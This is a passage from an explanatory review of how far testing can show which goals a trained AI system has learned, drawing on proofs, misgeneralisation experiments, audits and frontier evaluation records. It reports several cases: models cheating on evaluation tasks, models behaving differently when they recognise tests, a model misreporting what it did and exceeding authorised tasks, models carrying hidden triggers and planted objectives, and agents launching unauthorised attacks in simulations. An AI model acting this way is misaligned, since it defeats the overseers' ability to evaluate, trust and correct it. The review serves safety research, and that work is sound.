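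No test restricted to those interactions can therefore tell the two hypotheses apart. The last assumption is already that the two are indistinguishable, so the proof is essentially the one above and doesn't need evaluation awareness. Evaluation awareness is a reason to expect that such pairs exist, and that adding more tests recognisable as tests won't separate them.

One objection is that training may favour simple policies over ones that behave differently when tested. Santos-Grueiro replies that a small language model readily learned to behave differently when tested after being deliberately trained to do so. This shows that such a policy can be learned, but not that ordinary training tends to produce one. In the preprint, Santos-Grueiro also denies that a model that passes its tests must be deceptive, and regards testing as indispensable for finding failures.

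A corollary in the same paper shows that making tests resemble real use limits how differently a model can behave in them. Suppose tests and real uses are equally common, and let I be the information, in nats, that a model's inputs carry about which of the two it is in. The probability of any action can then differ between tests and use by at most √(2I), which is 10 percentage points when I = 0.005. Rare failures require a much tighter limit, and guaranteeing one of 0.01 percentage points requires I to be no more than five billionths of a nat. The quantity I also includes every difference between test inputs and real ones, such as their topics, and not only explicit signs of a test.

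### Choosing the questions

Random tests are inefficient if testers can list the candidate goals. *Statistical learning theory and robust concept learning* describes an alternative, which is to ask about cases on which the candidates disagree. If half of 1,000 candidate rules would block a certain email and half would deliver it, the correct answer eliminates 500 of them. Ten questions that each halve the remaining rules are enough to leave one. The essay is about learning a concept from a user's answers, but the same counting applies to questions put to a trained system.

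The method fails when no question splits the candidates evenly. Suppose the list contains the intended rule and 1,000 others, each of which differs from it on a single email, and that email is different for each rule. If the intended rule is correct, each question eliminates at most one rival, so removing them all takes 1,000 questions. According to the essay, very general classes, such as all computer programs, have this problem. The method also fails if the right rule is not on the list.

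In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) look for a "driver's test" that shows, with a few chosen questions, whether a robot has acceptable values. They call a robot exactly aligned in an environment if its policy is optimal under the human's reward function. They assume that the robot maximises a reward that is a weighted sum of features known to the human. They prove that exact alignment can then be verified efficiently if the human can query the robot's reward weights, its rewards, its values for states and actions, or its preferences between courses of action.

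An example shows why so few questions can be enough. Suppose emails come in 100 types, with a 1%, 2%, …, 100% chance of being wanted. The user's reward is 5 for each wanted email delivered, −1 for each unwanted one and 0 for blocking, so the assistant should deliver types with a chance above 1/6, which means those from 17% upwards. The assistant has unknown rewards a and b for delivering wanted and unwanted mail, so its expected reward for delivering a type with chance x is ax + b(1 − x), a straight line in x. If it strictly prefers to deliver the 17% type and to block the 16% type, the line crosses zero between them, so these two answers are enough to verify its choices on all 100 types.

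Observing the assistant's actions on those two types would not be enough. A system with a reward of zero everywhere is indifferent between all actions, so it could choose correctly twice by chance and do anything with the other 98. Brown and colleagues note that every policy is optimal under the zero reward, and that exact verification is impossible if testers can only query actions. Their positive theorem therefore depends on accurate reports of the robot's preferences or rewards. It also depends on the feature list. If the assistant's reward also depends on whether the sender is a stranger, and the list omits this, the assistant might pass both questions about contacts' mail and still block every job offer.

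They also report that a human who can construct the test environments can verify the robot's alignment across an infinite family of environments by observing its policy in only two carefully constructed ones. As with rewards inferred from demonstrations, changing the environment can distinguish goals that lead to the same actions in the original one.

### Learners that ask for help

Another approach is to guarantee good actions without identifying the goal. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues show why this is difficult with a problem they call "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward forever and another to low reward forever, and the learner can't tell which is which, so it can get the high reward only by risking the low one. Most regret theorems avoid this problem by assuming that a learner can recover from every mistake.

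In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) instead let the learner ask a mentor what to do. They assume *local generalisation*, meaning that what the learner knows about one situation carries over to others, but less reliably the less similar they are. The learner asks for help when a situation is unlike those it has met. Under standard further assumptions, both its average regret relative to the mentor and the share of steps on which it asks fall to zero over time, even if some mistakes are irreversible.

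With n features, the bound on average regret shrinks roughly as T^(−1/(2n+2)) over T steps. Halving the bound takes 16 times as many steps with one feature and about 4 million times as many with ten. The result also depends on how the learner measures similarity. If the assistant judges a stranger's job offer to be similar to earlier spam from strangers, it blocks the offer without asking. Local generalisation would not hold for that measure, so the theorem wouldn't apply.

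*Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) considers a learner that has no mentor and can only act or abstain. Its average regret can still approach zero if its inputs are independent draws from a fixed distribution. But if every input is far from anything it knows, it can't explore safely, and no such guarantee is possible.

The *learning-theoretic agenda* that Vanessa Kosoy set out in 2018 also aims at guarantees of this kind. It seeks a mathematical theory for proving that an agent learns to act well by its user's values, much as PAC theory is used to prove that a classifier learns to predict well. Kosoy showed in 2019 that a learner can approach optimal reward with an imperfect mentor, provided the mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one. The result, which Plaut and colleagues summarise, assumes finitely many possible situations and finitely many hypotheses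 about the environment, and the bound grows in proportion to the number of situations. Extending such proofs to large neural networks is still an open problem, because developers can't list a network's hypotheses or compute the probabilities that the learner needs.

### Training where the goals conflict

Developers can also look for situations in which pursuing a wrong goal leads to bad results, and train the policy there. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) analyses this idea, calling each possible situation a *level*. In most training levels, every policy that is optimal for a *proxy goal* is also optimal for the true goal. In a small fraction α, called *distinguishing* levels, some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal performs badly on the true goal.

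Ordinary training aims to maximise average reward over the training levels, but in practice it stops within some margin ε of the maximum. The paper's first theorem shows that, with rewards between 0 and 1, if α ≤ ε then at least one policy within the margin pursues the proxy goal after deployment. Suppose α is 0.5%, because that share of training mailboxes contains job replies from strangers, and ε is 1%. A policy that blocks all strangers then loses at most 0.5% of the possible reward in training, which is within the margin. If every mailbox in deployment contains such replies, the policy can fail in all of them. The theorem proves that this outcome is possible, but not that training will produce it.

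*Minimax-regret training* instead minimises the policy's regret on the worst possible mix of levels. The second theorem states that any policy within ε of the best value of this objective is within ε of optimal on every mix of levels. Because the policy observes which level it is in, one policy can be optimal in all of them, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that has regret of at most ε in each level, and therefore at most ε on average over any mix. In the example, this rules out the assistant that blocks strangers if blocking loses more than 1% of the reward in any available mailbox.

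This rules out goal misgeneralisation only under strong assumptions. The developers must be able to train on the distinguishing levels and have a correct reward for them, though they don't need to know the proxy goal or which levels are distinguishing. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that reward functions may be wrong in exactly these unusual cases. As with distributionally robust optimisation, the guarantee covers only the set that someone chose. It also doesn't identify the policy's internal goal, since any policy with low regret on every level satisfies it. In the team's gridworld experiments, existing regret-based methods were usually more robust to misgeneralisation than ordinary training but did not always prevent it.

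### Measurements inside the network

The proof that two policies can be indistinguishable assumes that testers record only inputs and responses. Santos-Grueiro points out that measuring the network's internal activity can distinguish the policies if that activity differs on some tested inputs, but does not claim that current tools are good enough for a reliable guarantee.

A *probe* is a small classifier that takes a network's internal activity as input. Suppose developers build one to detect when the assistant applies the rule "block strangers". In their tests, it detects 85% of such cases and wrongly flags 5% of the others. In use, it flags 13% of emails. Srivastava corrects for these errors as one would for a fallible judge, and estimates that the assistant applies the rule to (0.13 − 0.05)/0.80 = 10% of emails. This assumes that the error rates are the same in use as in the tests. If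 the false-alarm rate in use were 10%, the true share would be only 4%. Without labelled cases from use, the developers could not detect the difference.

Measuring the probe's error rates requires cases in which people already know which rule the network is applying. If the candidate rules lead to different actions on an email, the network's behaviour may be enough to identify the rule without a probe. Where the rules lead to the same action, the developers need another source of labels, such as models deliberately trained to follow one rule, but moving from those models to an ordinary one is also a distribution shift.

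Srivastava also gives a sample size for using a probe to estimate the average loss in deployment, but the formula behind it is wrong. The proof multiplies two group averages by the group sizes, while the formula omits these factors. Suppose a probe is 90% accurate on both kinds of input, 10% of inputs are triggers, and the loss is 1 on triggers and 0 elsewhere. The true average loss is 0.10, but the formula gives about 0.01 even with unlimited data. The error does not affect the correction for the flagged share or the lower bound for random tests.

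### Which goal training favours

If several goals fit the data equally well, the training process determines which one the system learns. *Singular learning theory*, which Sumio Watanabe developed, offers a way to compare them. It studies models such as neural networks, in which many different settings of the weights produce the same function. For each region of good weights, it defines a *learning coefficient*, λ, which is small if a large volume of nearby weights does almost equally well. Bayesian learning, which gives each setting of the weights a probability in light of n examples, assigns a region a total probability roughly proportional to

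exp(−n × average training loss) · n^(−λ).

Suppose one region of weights implements "block strangers" and another implements the intended rule, with equal training losses. If λ is smaller by 1 for "block strangers", that region is favoured by a factor of about n after n examples, ignoring constant factors. After 10,000 examples, that is about 10,000 to 1, and more data of the same kind favours the wrong rule further. If the intended rule has a slightly lower loss, it is eventually favoured instead. With an average loss lower by 0.001 and a λ higher by 10, this takes about 117,000 examples.

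In 2025 Simon Pepin Lehalleur, Jesse Hoogland and colleagues argued that alignment requires an understanding of how training data shape a network's internal structure, and proposed singular learning theory as a basis for that understanding. Such a theory could address which of the goals that fit the data a network is likely to learn, a question the indistinguishability argument leaves open. However, the formula describes Bayesian learning, whereas developers train networks by stochastic gradient descent, which may favour different regions. For large networks, researchers can only estimate λ near the weights that training has already found. The estimate measures the size of the region of good weights but doesn't identify the goal they implement.

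## Experiments in which the intended goal is known

A claim about a network's goal is hard to check when nobody knows which goal the training produced. In the experiments below, researchers know what the training rewarded or demonstrated, so they can build situations in which the intended goal and a plausible substitute require different actions.

### A coin at the end of the level

In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on 100,000 randomly generated levels that always had the coin at the right-hand end. The agent received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no other reward. They then tested it on levels with the coin in a random accessible place. The agent ran competently to the end of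 the level and generally ignored the coin.

Held-out levels from the training distribution could not have revealed that the agent had learned to run to the end rather than to reach the coin, because the coin is at the end of every one. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with ten training runs and tested every agent on levels it had not met. The agents still reached the end when the coin was in the middle, so unfamiliar layouts were not the problem. Making the coin invisible barely changed their reward, which suggests that they hit it only by accident.

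When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agent missed it far less often at test. In Shah and colleagues' version, spreading the coins over the last 20% of each training level was enough for the agent to collect coins anywhere. The 100,000 layouts had not helped, because none separated the coin from the end of the level.

Even with such a mixture, testers would have to score the random-coin levels separately, because an agent that ignored the coin would lose at most 2% of the total possible reward.

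"Move right" and "go to the end wall" both explain the original agent's behaviour. To tell them apart, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent ran straight through all 114 times it reached the wall, which fits "move right".

The agent's network also has a *critic*, which predicts future reward and guides the training of the part that chooses actions. The critic gave the highest values to positions just before the wall, and these values did not change significantly when a coin was present. Anyone who inferred the agent's goal from the critic would have been wrong about what the agent does.

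Langosco and colleagues found similar failures in three other tasks:

| Task | Training | Test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the cheese in a maze | Cheese always in the upper right corner | Cheese anywhere | Went to the corner |
| Find a yellow diagonal line | Line in a random place | A red line and a yellow gem | Usually chose the gem (89% of 102 trials) |
| Collect keys to open chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chest |

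The reward in the second task does not determine whether the agent should look for yellow things or for lines, so someone has to say which was intended. In the third task, the agent was never rewarded for collecting keys, but keys were scarce in training, so collecting every one was a good strategy.

### Failures without an obvious change of scene

Shah and colleagues count a failure as goal misgeneralisation only if the system is capable of pursuing the intended goal in the new situation. In one of their examples, an agent on a grid gains a point for each apple it collects and loses one whenever a monster catches it. It can also collect shields, which destroy monsters on contact. The researchers trained the agent on 25-step episodes, in which monsters are almost always present, and tested it on 200-step episodes. After the monsters were gone, it kept collecting shields and got fewer apples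 than agents trained on longer episodes. Testing on held-out 25-step episodes would not have revealed this failure. Training on 100-step episodes fixed it, because those included periods without monsters.

In another grid, the agent caused the shift itself. It earned a point for each tree it chopped, and trees grew back faster when more of them were standing. As it got better at chopping, it destroyed nearly all the trees and then earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. A random sample of its experience up to the point when its reward peaked would have shown only improvement. In a version where regrowth could stop completely, the agent never recovered.

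Shah and colleagues also gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion weights, ten worked examples of evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3. Each example had two unknowns and showed the model asking for their values before answering. Gopher also handled expressions with one or three unknowns. When there were none, it asked needless questions such as "What's 6?", although its instructions said to answer once all values were known. Testing it on more expressions with two unknowns would not have revealed this failure.

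These three cases were built to show the failure. A fourth came from an existing agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When paired with a partner that always took a wrong order, the agent kept following and did far worse than random movement, even though it could observe its own penalties. Shah and colleagues caution that their examples give little information about how common goal misgeneralisation is, because they designed many of them to display it.

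### How rare the revealing levels can be

Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved a theorem on minimax regret about levels that distinguish a proxy goal from the true one. They also measured how many of these levels are needed in training. They built three maze worlds and varied the share of distinguishing levels from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. They tested the agents on 256 levels from a generator that produces mostly distinguishing levels.

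Their baseline was *domain randomisation*, which draws training levels from a fixed distribution. It needed the following shares to avoid misgeneralisation:

| World | True goal | Proxy goal | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys | About 10% |

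The 2% that worked in CoinRun is therefore not a general rule. The shares also depend on how easy the proxy is to learn. In the dish world, the researchers encoded the dish's position six times in the agent's input to make misgeneralisation clearer.

An ordinary test on 256 held-out levels has a Hoeffding margin of 8.5 percentage points, so if 1% of levels are distinguishing levels, the test would probably miss an agent that fails all of them.

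The alternative methods store the levels on which the agent's regret seems highest and train on those more often. In the corner world, all of them generalised correctly when 1% of levels were distinguishing. The most successful combination also made small edits to stored levels and calculated regret exactly. It worked in all three worlds at every share of distinguishing levels above zero.

These methods fell short in two ways. They can't select a distinguishing level that never turns up, so when the share of such levels was zero, they worked only if the edits could create one. Also, calculating regret exactly requires solving every maze with a separate algorithm, which developers can't do for most real tasks. The practical substitute compares the agent's current reward on a level with the highest it has ever achieved there. In the keys world, agents rarely achieved a high reward on distinguishing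 levels by chance, so the substitute underestimated regret on those levels, and the editing method did worse than plain domain randomisation.

Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, tried to correct an agent without adding distinguishing levels to its training. They paused training on the cheese maze and asked GPT-4 what might go wrong. GPT-4 identified the confusion between the cheese and its location in 80% of queries. They then ran the agent in mazes with the cheese moved, had GPT-4 compare pairs of runs, and fitted a reward model to its preferences. They resumed training in the original mazes with the new reward.

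This improved generalisation in seven of the ten settings, which differed in how far the cheese could be from the corner during training. It did not help when the cheese was always in the corner, so both goals favoured the same actions in every training maze.

### Narrow training with broad effects

*Fine-tuning* is further training of a trained model, usually on a much smaller dataset. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on programming tasks whose example answers contained undisclosed security flaws. The model then behaved badly on questions unrelated to programming, for example by praising Nazis and giving dangerous medical advice. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*.

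The measured rate depended heavily on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, note that it was 20% on eight questions chosen afterwards because they gave interesting results, but 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. The 6% figure is the better estimate of an average rate.

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment by giving the models 240 unfinished sentences to complete. Another language model scored the completions from 0 to 10 for alignment. As a control, they fine-tuned copies of each model on secure code, since any fine-tuning may weaken a model's earlier safety training. GPT-4o again showed the effect. Of 12 openly available models, only two showed it in both training runs, and each had more than 200 billion weights. Three others showed it in one run.

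They also set aside 600 of their 6,000 programming examples. This held-out set measures only how well the model has learned to write insecure code. In one run with DeepSeek-V3.1, the model had acquired 93% of its final skill by step 8 of 40, with no significant sign of misalignment. By the end, it scored about three points lower than the control on the 10-point scale. Most of the misalignment therefore developed after the model had almost stopped improving at the training task.

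Stopping training early avoided detectable misalignment on those 240 sentences while keeping an average of 93% of the skill. But when Schreiber and Goldstein used adversarial prompts, an early-stopped version of Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained one.

Other studies from 2026 differ on how robust the effect is and what causes it. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced emergent misalignment but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the data. Once they controlled for response length, they found little support for earlier reports that a little good data quickly reverses it. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, varied the learning schedule for one narrow dataset and found no strong run that was better aligned elsewhere at a similar or lower training loss. That is consistent with early stopping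 if the stopped models have a somewhat higher loss. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) measures eight kinds of misaligned behaviour against matched harmless controls and treats the cause of the broad effects as an open question.

### Clean tests and hidden triggers

Developers could try to prevent emergent misalignment by mixing in harmless data. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues tested this with recipes in *Conditional misalignment* (2026). Every recipe for a fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient, and all the others were safe. After fine-tuning on a mixture with 20% fish recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to eight standard questions, but it gave some to versions of those questions that mentioned fish or the sea. "Hey I feel bored on a fishing trip" produced misaligned answers 8.7% of the time, while the version about a road trip produced none.

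The effect was larger with insecure code. GPT-4o trained on mixtures of harmless conversation and up to 90% insecure code gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. When it was instructed to format its answer as a Python string, a format that resembled the programming data, the rate was 22.3% with 20% insecure code and 25.0% with 90%.

Held-out recipes from the training mixture would have revealed the poison, but neither they nor the standard questions would have revealed the bad advice about fishing trips.

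The added data failed here for the same reason that 100,000 layouts failed in CoinRun, where the link between the coin and the end of the level stayed intact until coin positions were randomised. Safe recipes for other dishes leave the link between fish and poison intact. They even make it more informative, because the model can now predict from the dish whether to add poison. Safe fish recipes would have tested that link directly.

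Two other remedies had similar limits. Further training on 10,000 harmless conversations made models pass the standard questions, but code-like prompts still triggered misalignment. *Inoculation prompting* adds an instruction to the training examples that makes the bad behaviour acceptable, such as a statement that cheating on the task is allowed. After this training, instructions of a similar form could trigger misalignment even if they meant the opposite. Dubiński and colleagues still consider these methods useful because they often lower the rate of bad answers even when a trigger is present.

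### Looking for a planted objective

The tests above started from a guess about what might have gone wrong, but in a *blind audit* the auditors have to find a planted objective without being told what it is. Samuel Marks and colleagues ran one in 2025. They taught a language model about supposed errors in reward models and trained it to exploit some of them. The model also exploited others that its training had never rewarded, so its objective was broader than the examples.

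Three of the four teams that investigated the model found this objective. They had access to its weights and training data, and their methods included searching the data, trying to provoke revealing behaviour, and analysing the network's internal features. The fourth team could only send the model prompts, and did not find the objective. This suggests that access matters, but because only one team was restricted to prompts, differences in skill or luck could also explain the result.

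An ordinary held-out set would have been misleading here, since exploiting an error counts as success on new prompts like the ones in training. The researchers could see how far the objective extended because they had kept some of the errors out of training and knew to look for them.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., 2026) made audits repeatable with 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as excessive deference to users or a secret loyalty to a country. Asking a model directly does not reveal its planted behaviour. An automated investigator tried different sets of tools, and the most effective ones used other language models to write varied prompts for the model under test. Prompting alone can therefore find some planted behaviours if the prompts are varied enough.

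Models that had learned the planted behaviour from invented documents were easier to audit than models that had learned it from demonstrations, and stronger training against confessing made audits harder. The detection rate on such a benchmark therefore depends on its mix of training methods.

Researchers need to check that models show the behaviours planted in them. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models against criteria fixed in advance. To pass, a model had to show its documented behaviour in more than half of its responses to prompts meant to trigger it, and at a rate more than 20 percentage points higher than an ordinary model's. Only seven passed. An auditor who finds nothing in one of the other six may be missing a weak behaviour or correctly reporting that there is little to find.

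The paper's own detection method, which fine-tunes a limited number of parameters, worked on all seven models. Even if these were a random sample of models with clear behaviours, seven successes would be compatible with a true success rate as low as 65% at 95% confidence. The test also excluded weaker behaviours by design, and these may be the hardest to detect.

### Goals that nobody planted

Experiments in small worlds prove that a system trained with a correct reward can score highly on familiar cases and still learn the wrong goal. They can't show how often this happens in ordinary training, because researchers chose in advance which goals could be confused and often made them impossible to tell apart in training. Shah and colleagues suggest a more systematic study that would vary many features that stayed fixed during training and count how often a change reveals a wrong goal.

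For a real assistant, the number of such features is enormous. Shah and colleagues imagine a scheduling assistant trained before the COVID-19 pandemic, when its user always met friends in restaurants. It might learn to book restaurants rather than to arrange meetings wherever the user prefers. Testers would have had little reason to simulate a pandemic, whereas the designers of CoinRun's test knew they had to move the coin.

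When a real model behaves badly, it can be hard to tell whether it learned the wrong goal or did what its training rewarded. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant, gave detailed advice on shoplifting, although its developers wanted it to be harmless. Shah and colleagues first suggest that it had learned to be informative in all circumstances, because most of its training questions were innocent. But the people who rated its answers were told to put helpfulness above harmlessness during training, so they might have preferred the shoplifting advice, in which case the fault lay in the feedback.

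Planted objectives avoid this uncertainty, but they may differ from unplanned ones in ways that affect an audit. A goal planted by fine-tuning on one behaviour could leave clearer traces than one that forms gradually over long and varied training. But a model trained to deny its behaviour could be harder to audit than one with an unplanned goal and no such training. Nobody has a collection of ordinary models with independently verified goals on which to measure the difference, so the share of unplanned goals that these audits would miss is unknown.

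## Evaluation records of frontier models

Developers can't yet establish which goals a new model has learned, so they base release decisions largely on its behaviour in tests. They publish the results in documents called *system cards*, and outside evaluators sometimes publish their own results. These records give some evidence of how well a model's behaviour in pre-release tests represents its behaviour after release.

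### One model, three scores

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's *50% time horizon*, which is the length of task the model has a 50% chance of completing. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person would take. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as over 100 programming tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

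In June 2026 METR (2026) reported that it had no robust figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, because the model cheated so often. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. The estimate depended on how METR scored those attempts:

| Cheating attempts count as | Quantity estimated | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
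| Failures | Success within the rules | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Nothing (discarded) | Success when the model doesn't cheat | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Success by any means | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Suppose that, out of 100 attempts at tasks of one length, the model solves 40 honestly, cheats on 30 and fails the other 30. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 40/70 ≈ 57% if the cheating attempts are discarded. A million attempts in the same proportions would reduce sampling error and so narrow the interval around each rate, but the three rates would be just as far apart, because they use different losses or include different attempts.

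METR normally counts cheating as failure, which fits the intended objective of solving the task as instructed. But this may understate the model's ability, since a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. Discarding the cheating attempts doesn't fix this, because which tasks remain then depends on where the model cheated. It also left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

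The cheating attempts also show that solving a task and getting a passing score can require different actions, but they don't establish that GPT-5.6 Sol has a stable goal of getting high scores. METR notes that the wording of the tasks and the prompts around them can affect how often a model cheats.

### When a model recognises a test

A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. One early measure was how often models mentioned this in their written reasoning. OpenAI and the evaluator Apollo Research reported in September 2025 that the rate had risen from 2% to 20.6% in one experimental training run. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) also gives the 20.6% figure, and adds that covert harmful behaviour became more common when the awareness was removed and rarer when it was induced.

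A model's written reasoning can greatly understate what it can recognise. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues compared the two for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. In a set of tests for scheming, the model's reasoning mentioned an alignment test in 26.8% of cases, compared with 0.018% in real use. But when they showed separate copies of the model complete records and asked which were tests, the copies identified 98.9–100% of the records from each group of conventional tests and mistook 5.4% of real conversations for tests.

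Recognition alone doesn't bias a test. Suppose that the same tasks occur in tests and in use. Let a be the share of test tasks that the model treats as tests, and b the share of real tasks that it treats as tests. If its failure rate is f on tasks it treats as tests and g on all others, then

failure rate in use − failure rate in tests = (a − b) · (g − f).

The difference is zero if the model can't tell tests from real use (a = b) or if it acts the same way in both (f = g). If it tells them apart and acts differently in each, test cases and real ones are no longer exchangeable, so a confidence interval calculated from the tests doesn't apply to real use.

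For example, suppose a = 99% and b = 5%, which are close to GPT-5.2's rates when asked, and a model never fails when it suspects a test but fails 1% of the time otherwise. Its failure rate is then 0.01% in tests and 0.95% in use. There is a 37% chance that 10,000 tests find no failures, in which case the rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.03%, about a thirtieth of the true rate in use. If the testers knew which tests the model had not recognised, they could use only those, but there would be only about 100, and 100 tests without a failure would give an upper bound of about 3%.

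Testers usually don't know whether a model has recognised a test. *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* (Kumari) reports that Anthropic thinks its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers can currently detect. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Neo Research also found this ability in the Chinese models Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

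### How much the behaviour changes

The evidence on g − f is thinner and more mixed. According to the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, the model's internal activity largely distinguishes tests from real usage, but Anthropic had found only modest effects on behaviour. The two measurements need to go together, as the system card for a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2, shows. In 43% of its audit transcripts, an automated judge linked the model's internal awareness of a test to a choice the model made, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. As cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the card gives little or no indication of whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much.

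*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a small outside experiment from November 2026, measured such a change directly, using a task that tempts models to take a forbidden shortcut. Adding one line stating that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The rest of the task stayed the same, so the added line is the likely cause, but peralice calls the work tentative, and the rates come from a single environment.

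Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes an OpenAI study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, which found that a test made models look less safe than they are. Hsu and Arnesen compared how often six models respected warnings in the test and in similar cases from real programming work. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

Hsu and Arnesen attribute this to the models often misjudging what the test was for. Models succeeded in 61.3% of attempts where they correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, but in 22.8% of attempts where they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material, which could make ignoring a warning look right. This is a correlation, and the test cases matched the real ones only approximately. Still, g − f can evidently have either sign, so testers can't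 correct for awareness by assuming that models behave somewhat worse in real use.

The test remained useful for comparing models. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models that scored better on it also tended to respect warnings more often in real use. This resembles the image benchmarks on which accuracy fell but the ranking barely changed, though the evidence here is much weaker because it comes from only six models from one developer.

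Awareness also makes improvement harder to interpret. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved fairly openly, since this suggested that OpenAI would also detect worse tendencies. If future models show much less misbehaviour, METR could become more concerned, because the models might have learned to avoid detection rather than to behave better.

### Tests that stopped a release

Tests can be informative even when they aren't a representative sample. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved more deceptively in internal tests than its predecessor. It sometimes misreported what it had done and went beyond the tasks it was authorised to do. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the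 bar". The model was also better at completing complex tasks, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, so capability tests alone would have supported releasing it.

The decision to shelve the model didn't require an accurate estimate of how often it would misbehave in use. A single serious failure in a realistic test shows that the model can fail that way. However, the model was never released to the public, so nobody can check whether it would have behaved as badly in use as the tests suggested.

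Whether the released model, GPT-6 Astra, misbehaves more than GPT-5.6 Sol can depend on the choice of tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation with over 54,000 internal programming tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. But Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that in simulated cybersecurity tasks run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in 29.2% of runs and Sol in 6.3%.

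These results are compatible, since Astra may behave better on ordinary programming work and worse on the kind of task AISI chose. Some of the increase could also reflect greater skill, because a weaker model may attempt an attack and fail. AISI ran the tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards and cautioned that awareness of the simulation could have influenced the model's behaviour. Anyone who claims that one of the two models is better aligned overall therefore needs to state how much weight each kind of task should get.

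### Replaying real conversations

Williams and colleagues tried to make the test inputs as close to real use as possible. They took conversations with an earlier OpenAI model, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. Automated graders then counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the release, the same graders examined real conversations with the new model, so the researchers could compare the forecast with the outcome. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

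This design addresses awareness by bringing the value of a close to that of b. When asked, GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the replayed conversations and 5.4% of the real ones as tests. With rates this close, the model in the earlier example would fail at almost the same rate in tests and in use, even though it behaves perfectly whenever it suspects a test.

Where the real rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replay forecasts predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts predicted it correctly in 7 of those 13. With so few cases, the exact 95% interval for the replay's success rate is wide, from 64% to 99.8%, even if we treat the cases as independent.

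Forecasts of the rates themselves were less impressive. Across 60 combinations of misbehaviour and release, forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But some misbehaviours are consistently much more common than others, and a forecast that repeats the previous model's rates can also reflect this. For GPT-5.4, the replay was no more accurate overall than that simple forecast. It was closer to the actual rate for 8 of the 11 misbehaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9.

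The largest forecasting error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the replay software and the real product. Williams and colleagues estimate that without those differences the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the differences mattered more than the shift in what users asked for.

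They had registered their hypotheses and scoring rules in advance. They revised the GPT-5.4 forecasts after the model's release but before looking at the outcomes, and later corrected two errors in the comparison figures. The original forecasts were also no more accurate overall than the previous model's rates.

Replaying old conversations is a poor way to find very rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million. The old conversations may also contain no opportunity to misuse an ability that only the new model has.

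### Extrapolating to rarer failures

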